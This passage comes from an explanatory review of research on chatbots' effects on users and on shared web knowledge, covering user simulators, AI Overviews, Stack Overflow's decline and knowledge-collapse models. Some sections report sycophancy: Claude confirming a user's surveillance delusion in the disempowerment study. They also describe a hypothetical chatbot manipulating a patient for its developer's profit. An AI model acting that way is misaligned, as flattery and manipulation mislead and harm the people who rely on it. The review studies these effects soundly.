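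Assigning a type to a particular person is much harder. Biswas and colleagues simulated users who each followed a known rule for ten trials, then tested whether their method could identify the rule. It succeeded for 60% of the users whose rule was never to change their beliefs. For six other rules, the success rate ranged from 4% to 48%. A company that labeled someone a "cautious user" after ten questions would often be wrong.

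### Language models as stand-ins for people

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use simulated users, which are language models prompted or trained to respond as people would.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared individual people with simulations of them. They asked 391 people in the UK to give their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and give their views again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view, along with the same comments.

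Five of the six models showed no significant bias on average. Their predictions of an individual's final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points. Keeping these errors low was easier because the models already had the starting view and many participants didn't change theirs. When the models had to guess the starting view from the personal details, all six were systematically wrong about the final views.

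The models also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They chose neutral positions too often, and their rankings of which comments were convincing were unrelated to the participants' rankings. Adding demographic and personality details, a common way to make simulated people realistic, didn't consistently help.

Pohl and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Roesler in which language models moved towards advice far more readily than people did. Simulating users with such a model would exaggerate how much AI answers influence them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether a reply would change the view expressed in an online post, and the judgements of all eight agreed only slightly with the human record. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive, so a researcher could find a large or a small effect by choosing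 a different model.

### Simulated users are too helpful

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users in longer conversations. They gave 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, to 451 people and 31 simulated users. Both groups dealt with the same AI agent.

| | People | Simulated users |
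|---|---|---|
| Similarity to people (0 to 100) | 92.7 | 76.0 at best |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Short messages | 29% | 1% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15% | 49% (GPT-4o) |

(The 92.7 comes from comparing groups of participants with each other.)

A real customer might write that they need help with a return, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message. The extra detail makes the agent's job easier. It would also hide a problem found in the Oxford medical study, in which people often left out important symptoms.

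Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored no higher than 67. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some behaviors became more human, but the overall score in a small test fell from 71 to 65. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

The problem can also carry over to new chatbots, because developers train some of them on conversations with simulated users. Training only with cooperative users gives an assistant little incentive to learn to ask for missing facts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects the resulting assistant.

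### When the simulator makes the same mistakes

The main danger is that a simulator may share the errors of the system it is supposed to test. For example, if a chatbot has learned the wrong cargo figure for the Toyota 4Runner from the car-buying experiment, a simulated buyer based on the same model has probably learned it too and will not question it. If the same model then rates the conversation, it may record that the buyer was satisfied and correctly informed.

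Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and real users notice 4 of them and accept the other 6. A simulated user that shares 8 of the chatbot's mistakes can notice at most 2, so it accepts at least 8. A study that used it in place of real users would therefore overestimate overreliance. If it were also used to rate the chatbot without a separate answer key, the study would underestimate the chatbot's error rate, because it would report at most 2 errors instead of 10.

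A simulator from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Pohl and colleagues tested six models from a range of developers, and all six shared the same three biases about how people change their minds. Language models also tend to rate generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of conversations were higher than those of the people who had taken part, by 18% of the scale.

Fixed automatic checks aren't a good substitute for people either. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the automatic check marked some conversations as failures, but participants considered 71% of them successful.

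Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of the same tasks to check the conclusions. This seems right. Simulators are useful for finding which of 50 designs are worth testing, but a claim about how much people's beliefs change needs evidence from people.

### What a chatbot can infer about its user

A chatbot can adapt to a user without a separate user model. If someone asks whether a painkiller is safe with heart tablets and mentions a grandson, the text contains clues about their age and health that can shape the answer.

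Researchers can look inside a model for inferences about its users. For example, they take conversations in which they know the user's age group and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the age group from those numbers, and test it on new conversations. In 2024, a Harvard team used this method to read an open chatbot model's inferences about users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that it affects the answers, so the team also altered the activations and found that the chatbot's answers changed. The model's inferences can be wrong or rest on stereotypes.

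This knowledge can help a user or be used against him. Suppose a chatbot could tell that the man with the cough was 78% sure and would stop his tablets at 80%. It could advise him to phone the pharmacist before changing anything. If its developer earned money from a rival drug, it could instead add an alarming detail to push him past 80%. Both replies rely on the same inference, and which one the chatbot gives depends on how its developer has trained or instructed it. Training a chatbot on users' approval may also lead it to use such inferences to please them.

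It is less clear how much knowing about the user adds to a chatbot's influence. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) cites debates in which GPT-4 with personalized arguments outperformed human opponents. However, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) compared chatbots that varied in warmth and in how much they used the user's context, and between 38% and 44% of participants in every group switched from approval to rejection. People therefore seem to have relied on each version to a similar degree.

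### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Experiments and simulations can't show how often people are misled in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, value judgments are not authentically their own, or actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each of these:

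- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a delusion, for example, or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages that Claude wrote to a romantic interest.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion, and on conditions that might make it more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to the chatbot. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

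| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, health and wellness | about 5% |
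| The same, software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The most common cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, while outright fabrication was rare. Some users moved from a vague suspicion to an elaborate story about being watched while Claude replied "CONFIRMED", which is the loop described in the section on sycophancy. Most conversations with potential for reality distortion became worse as they went on.

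Users' ratings would reveal only some of these problems. Among conversations that users rated, those with signs of regretted actions got fewer thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of a distorted belief got more. The higher ratings make sense because someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false.

### How far to trust the rates

The rates depend on a classifier finding very rare events. The 0.076% rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those would be false alarms. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

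The study could also have missed many cases. The first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't identify a user who stopped a medicine and never mentioned it again. A Claude model rated the conversations with Claude, so if both models had the same fact wrong, the rating would probably be "none". For these reasons, as Sharma and colleagues say, the figures for users who adopted distorted beliefs or acted against their values are likely to be too low, though false alarms would raise them.

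The researchers also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so changes in topic can't explain all of it. But different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The data don't show that newer versions of Claude caused the rise. Other companies' chatbots have different users and behave differently, so their rates could be higher or lower.

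### Logs, surveys and experiments

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often something happens in ordinary use, even if it is rare | Private beliefs, later actions, and what would have happened without the AI |
| Surveys | What people think, feel and say they did | Whether their reports are accurate and whether the AI was the cause |
| Randomized experiments | Whether an answer changed beliefs or behavior | Rare harms, slow changes and how often people meet such answers |

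*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of user scrutiny in real conversations, makes the same point about logs, which record what users say next but usually not what they believe or decide. A user who writes "thanks, that helps" may have been persuaded or may just be ending the conversation.

Experiments can be too small to measure rare effects. If 2,000 people each had one ordinary conversation with Claude, probably only one or two of the conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. An experiment of that size couldn't show whether a new version had halved the rate.

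The methods work better together. A company could use logs to find a common type of risky conversation, randomly give users one of two versions of the chatbot, and a month later ask those who agree to take part what they believe and what they have done. Random assignment would show whether the version made a difference, and the follow-up would detect effects that never appear in the chat. The company would have to get consent and protect people in crisis. Many users wouldn't answer the follow-up, which could bias the results if more users of one version failed to respond.

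### Testing models for their psychological effects

Developers usually test whether a model's answers are correct and safe. Economides and colleagues propose also testing how a conversation affects the user's reasoning, emotions and decisions, which they call the model's "psychological competence". In their example, a user describes a conflict with someone. One chatbot accepts the user's assumption that the other person meant harm and recommends confronting them. Another acknowledges the user's feelings, considers other explanations and leaves the decision to the user.

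One proposal is to test five areas: whether the system understands the user's situation, responds suitably to emotion, avoids claiming too much authority, leaves users room to judge for themselves, and allows for differences such as age and vulnerability. AI raters would screen models before release, expert panels would rate conversations during use, and psychological questionnaires would track users over time.

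The proposal addresses a real gap, because a factually correct answer can still make someone too confident or too dependent. But it is conceptual and has no data. Its parts could also conflict, and a single score would hide these trade-offs. For example, a firm warning to a user who wants to stop taking a heart drug leaves less room for independent judgment, but it may be what the user needs.

The ratings also need testing against real effects. Users may take a reply as approval even when an expert considers it balanced. Cheng and colleagues said people often took "neutral" replies about quarrels this way. Researchers could have AI raters and experts score the replies from an experiment like theirs, then check whether the scores predict which users became more willing to apologize. If they don't, a developer that trains its models to raise the scores could end up with chatbots that sound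 more careful but affect people just as before.

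## Do AI answers draw people away from the sources behind them?

AI answers affect the websites that supply their material as well as the people who read the answers. Before AI summaries, the man with the cough might have searched for his tablet's side effects and opened a page that a pharmacist had written for a health site. The site could show him advertisements or sell him a subscription, and its editors could see from visitor counts which pages people found useful. The search engine had pages worth listing and sold advertising beside the results. This exchange of content for visitors paid for much of the open web for about two decades.

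Visits matter even to Wikipedia, which sells no advertising. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites research suggesting that a bigger audience gives volunteers more reason to write and maintain articles. It also cites studies showing that Spanish news sites lost visitors when Google News became unavailable in Spain. Google News shows headlines and links, so it had been sending readers to those sites. An AI Overview also has links, but a reader who gets the whole answer from the summary has less reason to follow them.

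### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

In the Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. These people made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of them brought up an AI Overview.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
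|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows overviews more often for questions and long queries, so the two columns cover different kinds of search. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this with a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

log-odds of a click = a + b × (overview shown) + c × (features of the query) + u.

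The features are the query's length, whether it starts with a question word, and whether it contains both a noun and a verb. The term u is each person's tendency to click, and including it keeps a few heavy clickers from distorting the result. The estimate for b was −0.68, which means the odds of a click were about half as high with an overview. The full model also lets b vary with the type of query. For an eight-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds were only about a quarter lower, though that figure is imprecise.

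The model uses only three facts about each query, so it can't show that overviews caused the difference, as Chapekis and colleagues acknowledge. It treats "shingles rash duration" and "shingles vaccine appointment" as equivalent, but a sentence can answer the first, while the second requires a visit to a website. If Google shows overviews mostly for searches like the first, people would click less on those pages even if they ignored the overview. The researchers also repeated the searches in April to see which produced overviews, so they probably mislabeled some of the March pages.

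### Removing the overview at random

A randomized experiment avoids these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 US desktop Chrome users and followed them for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

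| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search when Google had no overview to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |

As a check, the last row covers pages where the extension changed nothing, and the two groups behaved alike on them. Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen have since revised to 39.8%. People didn't search more to make up for it. Those who clicked stayed on the sites about as long in both groups, contrary to Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors.

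Google put more than 80% of the overviews at the top of the page, and only those reduced clicks. Moving an overview further down might not restore the lost visits, because Google may choose the lower position for a different kind of query.

Only 42% of searches triggered an overview, so the loss across all searches is smaller than 38%. On these figures, overviews removed about 0.1 clicks per search on average, or 15% of the total. Aral and colleagues, using a fixed list of queries, found overviews on 67% of US searches. If Google showed them that often across all searches, the loss would be about 25%.

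A website can't do much on its own to avoid losing clicks to AI overviews. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of clicks, so being cited brings few visitors. A site that blocks Google from summarizing its pages still loses clicks if Google writes the overview from other sites.

Agarwal and Sen also found that people who lost the overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, and they conclude that overviews divert traffic without a measurable benefit to users. But participants rated two weeks of searching from memory, and they may have forgotten small benefits such as saving ten seconds on a search.

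A third group of 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search page, for every search. Those who stayed clicked through to far fewer websites, but this result is only suggestive because many people in the group removed the extension or found a way around it.

AI overviews probably don't explain all of the recent fall in visits to publishers' sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% year over year during eight weeks in mid-2025. But *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news sites lost direct visits as well as search visits after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and people who go straight to a news site don't see an overview on the way.

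### Do chatbot users visit fewer websites?

People can click less per search without visiting fewer websites overall. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that people visited a wider range of sites after they started using a chatbot. They studied browsing records from the research firm Comscore for 4,394 people who started between August 2023 and January 2024. They counted people as having started once they had used a chatbot three weeks in a row.

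The study uses a staggered-adoption design, a version of the difference-in-differences method that Strömberg and colleagues applied to Chinese students. Because people started at different times, the study can compare the change in browsing among people who started in September, for example, with the change over the same weeks among people who hadn't started yet.

The number of different sites people visited rose immediately and stayed higher for several weeks, though the increase shrank. Web searches also rose briefly. But people don't start using a chatbot at random moments. A woman who decides to move abroad, for example, may try a chatbot and also visit dozens of visa and housing sites that she would have visited anyway. We would expect such a project to produce a sudden rise that fades. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They adjusted for visits to email sites, which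 helps account for how much time people spend online but not for what they are trying to do. They also cite work by Padilla and colleagues, who used the same company's data and found that searches and visits to some kinds of website fell after people started using chatbots.

In a second dataset, of 308 Chrome users in 2025, browsing sessions with searches but no chatbot covered an average of 17.2 sites if an AI Overview appeared and 12.1 if none did. Much of this gap is probably due to session length, because one overview was enough to put a session in the first group, and sessions with more searches had more chances to include one. In an analysis of chatbot users that accounted for session length, the gap was only about two sites.

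The findings on clicks and on browsing can both be true. Suppose the woman who is moving abroad makes 100 searches that bring up an overview, and clicks 38 times instead of 61. In the same month she visits ten sites that are new to her. She has seen more of the web, but the sites in her search results have lost 23 visits and earn nothing from her visits to the new sites. The Comscore results predate AI Overviews, so they can't show how overviews affect browsing.

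The experiment is much stronger evidence that overviews take visits from websites than the browsing data are that chatbots give visits back.

### Which sources the answers use

An AI answer also affects which sites get the remaining visits. Aral and colleagues' finding that AI answers vary less than ordinary results depends on what they counted as variety. A language model converted each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. For each page of results, Aral and colleagues then calculated

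variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of passages.

A passage was the short extract under each link in ordinary search, and a sentence or bullet point from the overview in AI search. The measure therefore compares ten extracts by different writers with the sentences of a single answer. Sentences that build on each other are bound to be closer in meaning. Aral and colleagues paraphrased them as a check, but paraphrasing doesn't change that. The result shows that readers see a narrower range of statements, but not that the overview left out an important view.

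The evidence that AI answers link less often to small sites is mixed. When Aral and colleagues averaged over searches, they found that AI answers linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most visited domains and less often to the rest. But in their supplement, they report that 23.3% of the domains cited by AI answers were missing from a list of the top million, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results. They may have counted the two results differently, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

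Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cite more sites with medium or low credibility, which they grouped together as "low", along with more right-leaning and centrist sites and fewer left-leaning ones. This finding describes a minority of the sources, because the credibility ratings come from a database of media outlets and covered only about a fifth of the domains. Sources still matter when few people click on them, because they supply the content of the answer and links can raise trust in it.

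### Visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the launch of AI Overviews in the United States as a natural experiment. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that didn't get overviews by default until 2025 or later. They compared search visits to the same articles in different languages, with about half a million article pairs in each comparison.

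| Edition | Search visits per article per month, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to the English edition fell to 84.3% of their earlier level and visits to the German edition fell to 89.2%, so about two-thirds of the English decline probably had causes other than overviews, such as the time of year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute a fall of about 5.5% to overviews. The comparison with French gives 4.8%. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

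This estimate is less certain than the one from the randomized experiment. It assumes that the English and German editions would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, and only five earlier months are available to check that. The German result would no longer be statistically significant if the editions drifted apart for other reasons after May by much more than 40% of their largest earlier divergence. A comparison with the Japanese edition over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5%, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the language chosen. The estimates all have the same direction as the experiment's result.

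PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) mentions a larger fall of 8% in human visits to Wikipedia over a year, but without a comparison group. There is less evidence on whether people write less for Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT launched, but there were only weak signs that editing fell.

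### Questions on Stack Overflow

The largest fall in contributions is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. PPC Land gives these yearly totals from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

In September 2026 there were 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

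The decline began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. If that rate had continued, users would have asked about 1.05 million questions in 2025, or about 820,000 at the 2020 to 2022 rate of about 15% a year. The earlier decline can therefore account for between about a quarter and two-fifths of the fall since 2022.

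AI is the most likely cause of most of the remaining decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Beginners and experts both posted less.

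Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that this comparison also picks up anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities and found no decline in posts in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. Their data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They then ran the same analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect, and found differences as large as those in published studies. Posting trends in online communities diverge anyway, which may explain part of the 25%, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of more than 90% in three years.

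Stack Overflow also had problems of its own. New users had long complained of hostile moderators who closed their questions. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a smaller sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, the most highly rated members wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. These experts had mostly stopped answering before AI assistants arrived. Chatbots are more attractive when a forum has already lost many of its experts.

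The kinds of question that disappeared also suggest that AI was responsible. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where language models had the most text to learn from.

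If Han and colleagues' percentages held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in late 2025. They say that more complex knowledge "persists", and advanced questions do make up a larger share of the total, but the total is much smaller.

According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a Stack Overflow executive said that people reporting the site's death were confusing a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. This is a fair point about the roughly 24 million questions already on the site, which people and language models can still use. But those pages don't cover faults in software released after programmers stopped posting.

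## Could widespread use of AI answers shrink shared knowledge?

A programmer who works out how to fix a new software fault and posts the fix helps everyone who meets the fault later. If a chatbot fixes it for her, she has nothing to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models mathematically what happens when a whole community stops learning in this way. Most work on this question uses such models because nobody can run an experiment on the world's stock of knowledge. The models can prove what follows from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

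### Learning as a by-product

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as the fact that some blood-pressure drugs cause a cough, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's case, such as which tablet a man with a cough takes and when he started it. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when you have the other.

The model measures both by their precision, which is higher when people's estimates are closer to the truth. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, Y the precision of what a person knows about their own case, and G the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful. G is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4. In the simplest version,

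chance of a good decision = G(X) × G(Y).

Effort spent on learning raises Y, which is the person's private reward. It also adds a little to X, but each person's share is so small that nobody takes it into account. AI advice raises Y directly, so people have less reason to make the effort. General knowledge also goes out of date as new drugs and new software appear. If E is what the community's learning adds in one period and D is how much the world changes,

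1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + E) + D.

### The conditions for collapse

From that equation, keeping X constant requires

E = D × X² / (1 − D × X),

which is close to D × X² when X is small. Whether people supply that much depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. The payoff is proportional to G(X), which behaves like the square root of X near zero, so effort behaves like X to the power ε/2.

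If ε is above 4, that power is above 2, and effort shrinks faster than the amount needed. A community with very little general knowledge then loses the rest. This is knowledge collapse, in which shared knowledge runs down because people no longer do the learning that replenishes it. A community that starts with plenty can keep it unless the AI's accuracy passes a second threshold, above which every starting point leads to collapse. If ε is below 4, better AI still lowers general knowledge, but X settles above zero for any finite AI accuracy.

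### A small numerical version

Suppose D is 0.2, ε is 5, and people start with a precision of 1 about their own case. Each person makes so little effort that the burden on them and the direct effect on their own decisions are negligible, but the community's pooled effort adds 40 × G(X)⁵ each period. Without AI, X settles at 4.4 and people make good decisions 66% of the time.

A moderate AI adds 0.5 to everyone's precision about their own case, which lowers the benefit of effort by 36% and effort itself by 90% at a given X. A strong AI adds 1, which lowers the benefit by 57% and effort by 98.5%.

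| Periods since the AI arrived | X, moderate AI | Good decisions | X, strong AI | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 75% | 4.4 | 81% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 72% | 2.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 70% | 1.8 | 69% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 69% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 69% | 1.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 68% | 0.6 | 49% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 68% | 0.4 | 39% |

The strong AI looks better in the first period, but by the third people are worse off than they were without it. With the moderate AI, they stay slightly better off. In this example, collapse becomes certain when the AI adds about 0.76. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an intermediate accuracy is best in the long run. Here that accuracy is about 0.35, at which 70% of decisions are good.

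The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which Acemoglu and colleagues assume rather than estimate. If ε is 2 instead of 5, and the community again starts at 4.4, the same strong AI lowers X only to 3.2. The AI then permanently improves the community's decisions instead of ruining them, with people making good ones 78% of the time. The elasticity probably varies by field. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, the MIT Stone Center, points out that learning responds less in professions with mandatory training.

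Two other assumptions are doubtful. The model is too pessimistic in treating personal advice as worthless to someone who lacks general knowledge, since the man with the cough can follow good advice to phone his pharmacist without knowing any pharmacology. It is also too optimistic in assuming that AI stays just as accurate while the general knowledge that real systems learn from disappears. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model, concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed, and that is a fair reading of the mathematics.

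### What if AI discovers things itself?

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an inflow of general knowledge, s, that doesn't depend on human learning:

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + E + s) + D.

If s is above zero, knowledge can no longer run down to nothing. Better AI advice still lowers X, but only to a floor.

The inflow can be small. In the strong-AI example, an inflow of s = 0.5 stops the fall at about X = 1.5 and brings good decisions back to 66%, the level before AI. People had been adding about 33 each period, so this inflow is less than 2% of what they added. It is enough because each addition matters much more when little is known. Other numbers would give a different percentage, but total collapse depends on the inflow being zero.

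AI can add new knowledge in mathematics, because AI systems now prove open theorems and a computer can check the proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof checking, games and the search for algorithms as areas where AI can create novelty, because a machine can check whether the result is right. A complete collapse of shared knowledge is therefore implausible in mathematics.

The answer is less clear for other fields, because a new theorem can't show whether a new tablet causes a cough. Somebody has to give the tablet to patients and record what happens. AI can help design the trial and analyze the data, but it can't replace the patients. Software is somewhere in between. An AI can run a program and test whether a fix works, but if it does this in a private chat, the next person's AI may have to find the same fix again. An AI's discovery becomes part of shared knowledge only if someone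 publishes it.

### Pages that no longer pay for themselves

Shared knowledge can also shrink when publishing it earns too little money. Chan (2026) shows in *AI and the Collapse of the www* that web content that is expensive to produce can become unsustainable even if the content is truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and its users are rational. The AI platform gives too little weight to the future loss of content, so it sends too few visitors to the sites it draws on. The content then becomes "subcritical", meaning that it no longer earns enough to reproduce itself.

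A simple version of the condition is that a page survives if

V × (1 − e) × r ≥ c,

where V is the visits it would get without AI, e the share that AI answers remove, r the income per visit and c the cost of keeping the page up to date. Suppose a page about a new drug costs $150 a year and gets 10,000 visits worth 2 cents each, or $200. If it loses 38% of them, as in the experiment that removed AI Overviews at random, its income falls to $124 and the publisher stops updating it. A page of horoscopes that costs $20 survives. Nobody made a mistake here. Each user got a correct answer and saved time, and the information that was expensive to produce disappeared first.

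Chan adds a second feedback loop. Website visits also show which sources people find useful, so when visits fall, ordinary search gets worse and more people turn to AI. Chatbots replace few of the lost visits. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that users followed a link to a website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, works out a similar idea for the whole body of pages that AI companies can read. If N is the amount of usable content and e is now the share of its value that AI answers keep,

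change in N = n(e) × N × (1 − N / N_max) − λ(e) × N.

The first term is new content, which publishers fund from their income, and the second is content going out of date. As e rises, publishers earn less, so n falls. They also move towards live data and other material that dates quickly, so λ rises. Once λ exceeds n, the web shrinks towards nothing.

The best publishers also leave first, because they can earn more from subscriptions or licenses, while blocking AI crawlers costs every publisher the same. This can make the decline abrupt. With one set of made-up values, no publisher leaves until AI answers keep half of the value, at which point N settles at 40% of its maximum. When AI answers keep 53%, the best 23% of publishers have left and N falls towards zero. Peyronnet proves that an AI company planning for the long run would keep e below the threshold. But under a further mathematical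 condition, e moves towards the threshold as more companies compete, because each company gains from what it takes and shares the loss with the rest.

This result holds only if all new content depends on publishers' income. Universities, health services and Wikipedia's volunteers produce content without it, and a steady supply from them would prevent extinction, just as AI discoveries do in the other model. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, also points out that AI lowers the cost of producing content. If it cut the cost of the drug page from $150 to $100, the page would survive on $124. Lower costs and lower income have opposite effects on the supply of content, and theory can't determine which effect is larger.

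### AI text in a shared archive

People and AI systems increasingly write the same archives that both learn from. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model this with five variables: the archive's size K, its quality, human skill H, the AI's skill, and the number of questions people ask the AI, Q. The central equation is

change in K = α_H × H + α_A × Q × g − δ × K.

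Humans add material at a rate that depends on their skill, AI adds material at a rate that depends on how much people use it, and old items drop out. The gate, g, is the share of AI text that editors or reviewers let in.

When AI contributes a modest share of new material, the archive and human skill both grow faster than they would without AI, though quality is slightly lower. If AI writes most of the new material and people learn mainly from AI answers, human skill, AI skill and quality all decline together, and people ask even more questions because they know less.

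Nettasinghe and Zhao report that a stricter gate prevents this collapse, but their simulations don't isolate the gate's effect. The run with the strict gate also had five times the rate of human contributions and a lower rate of AI ones, so those changes may account for part of the improvement. The model also defines the AI's accuracy as its skill, a number below 1, multiplied by the archive's quality. AI text is therefore always worse than the archive it joins, so the model can't represent an AI that corrects errors in Wikipedia.

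They also fitted the equation to Wikipedia. After ChatGPT's release, the human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22 and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96. Q in this fit is Wikipedia's page views, so the result shows that the number of new pages came to follow page views more closely and the number of active editors less closely. It doesn't show that AI wrote more of the pages, because nobody checked who or what wrote them.

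### Training on one's own output

AI models themselves may also lose knowledge. If developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote, rare facts and unusual phrasings drop out first, and after enough rounds the output becomes uniform and inaccurate. Researchers call this model collapse. *AI Search Collapse*, a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, reports a similar effect when AI systems retrieve their own earlier answers as references.

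Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, treat it as a social dilemma. Two people share a task, and each can do their half, leave it undone or give it to AI. Human work is worth b and costs c_h in effort. AI work costs less, c_a, but its value falls with the share of people x who use AI:

value of AI work = b − m × x.

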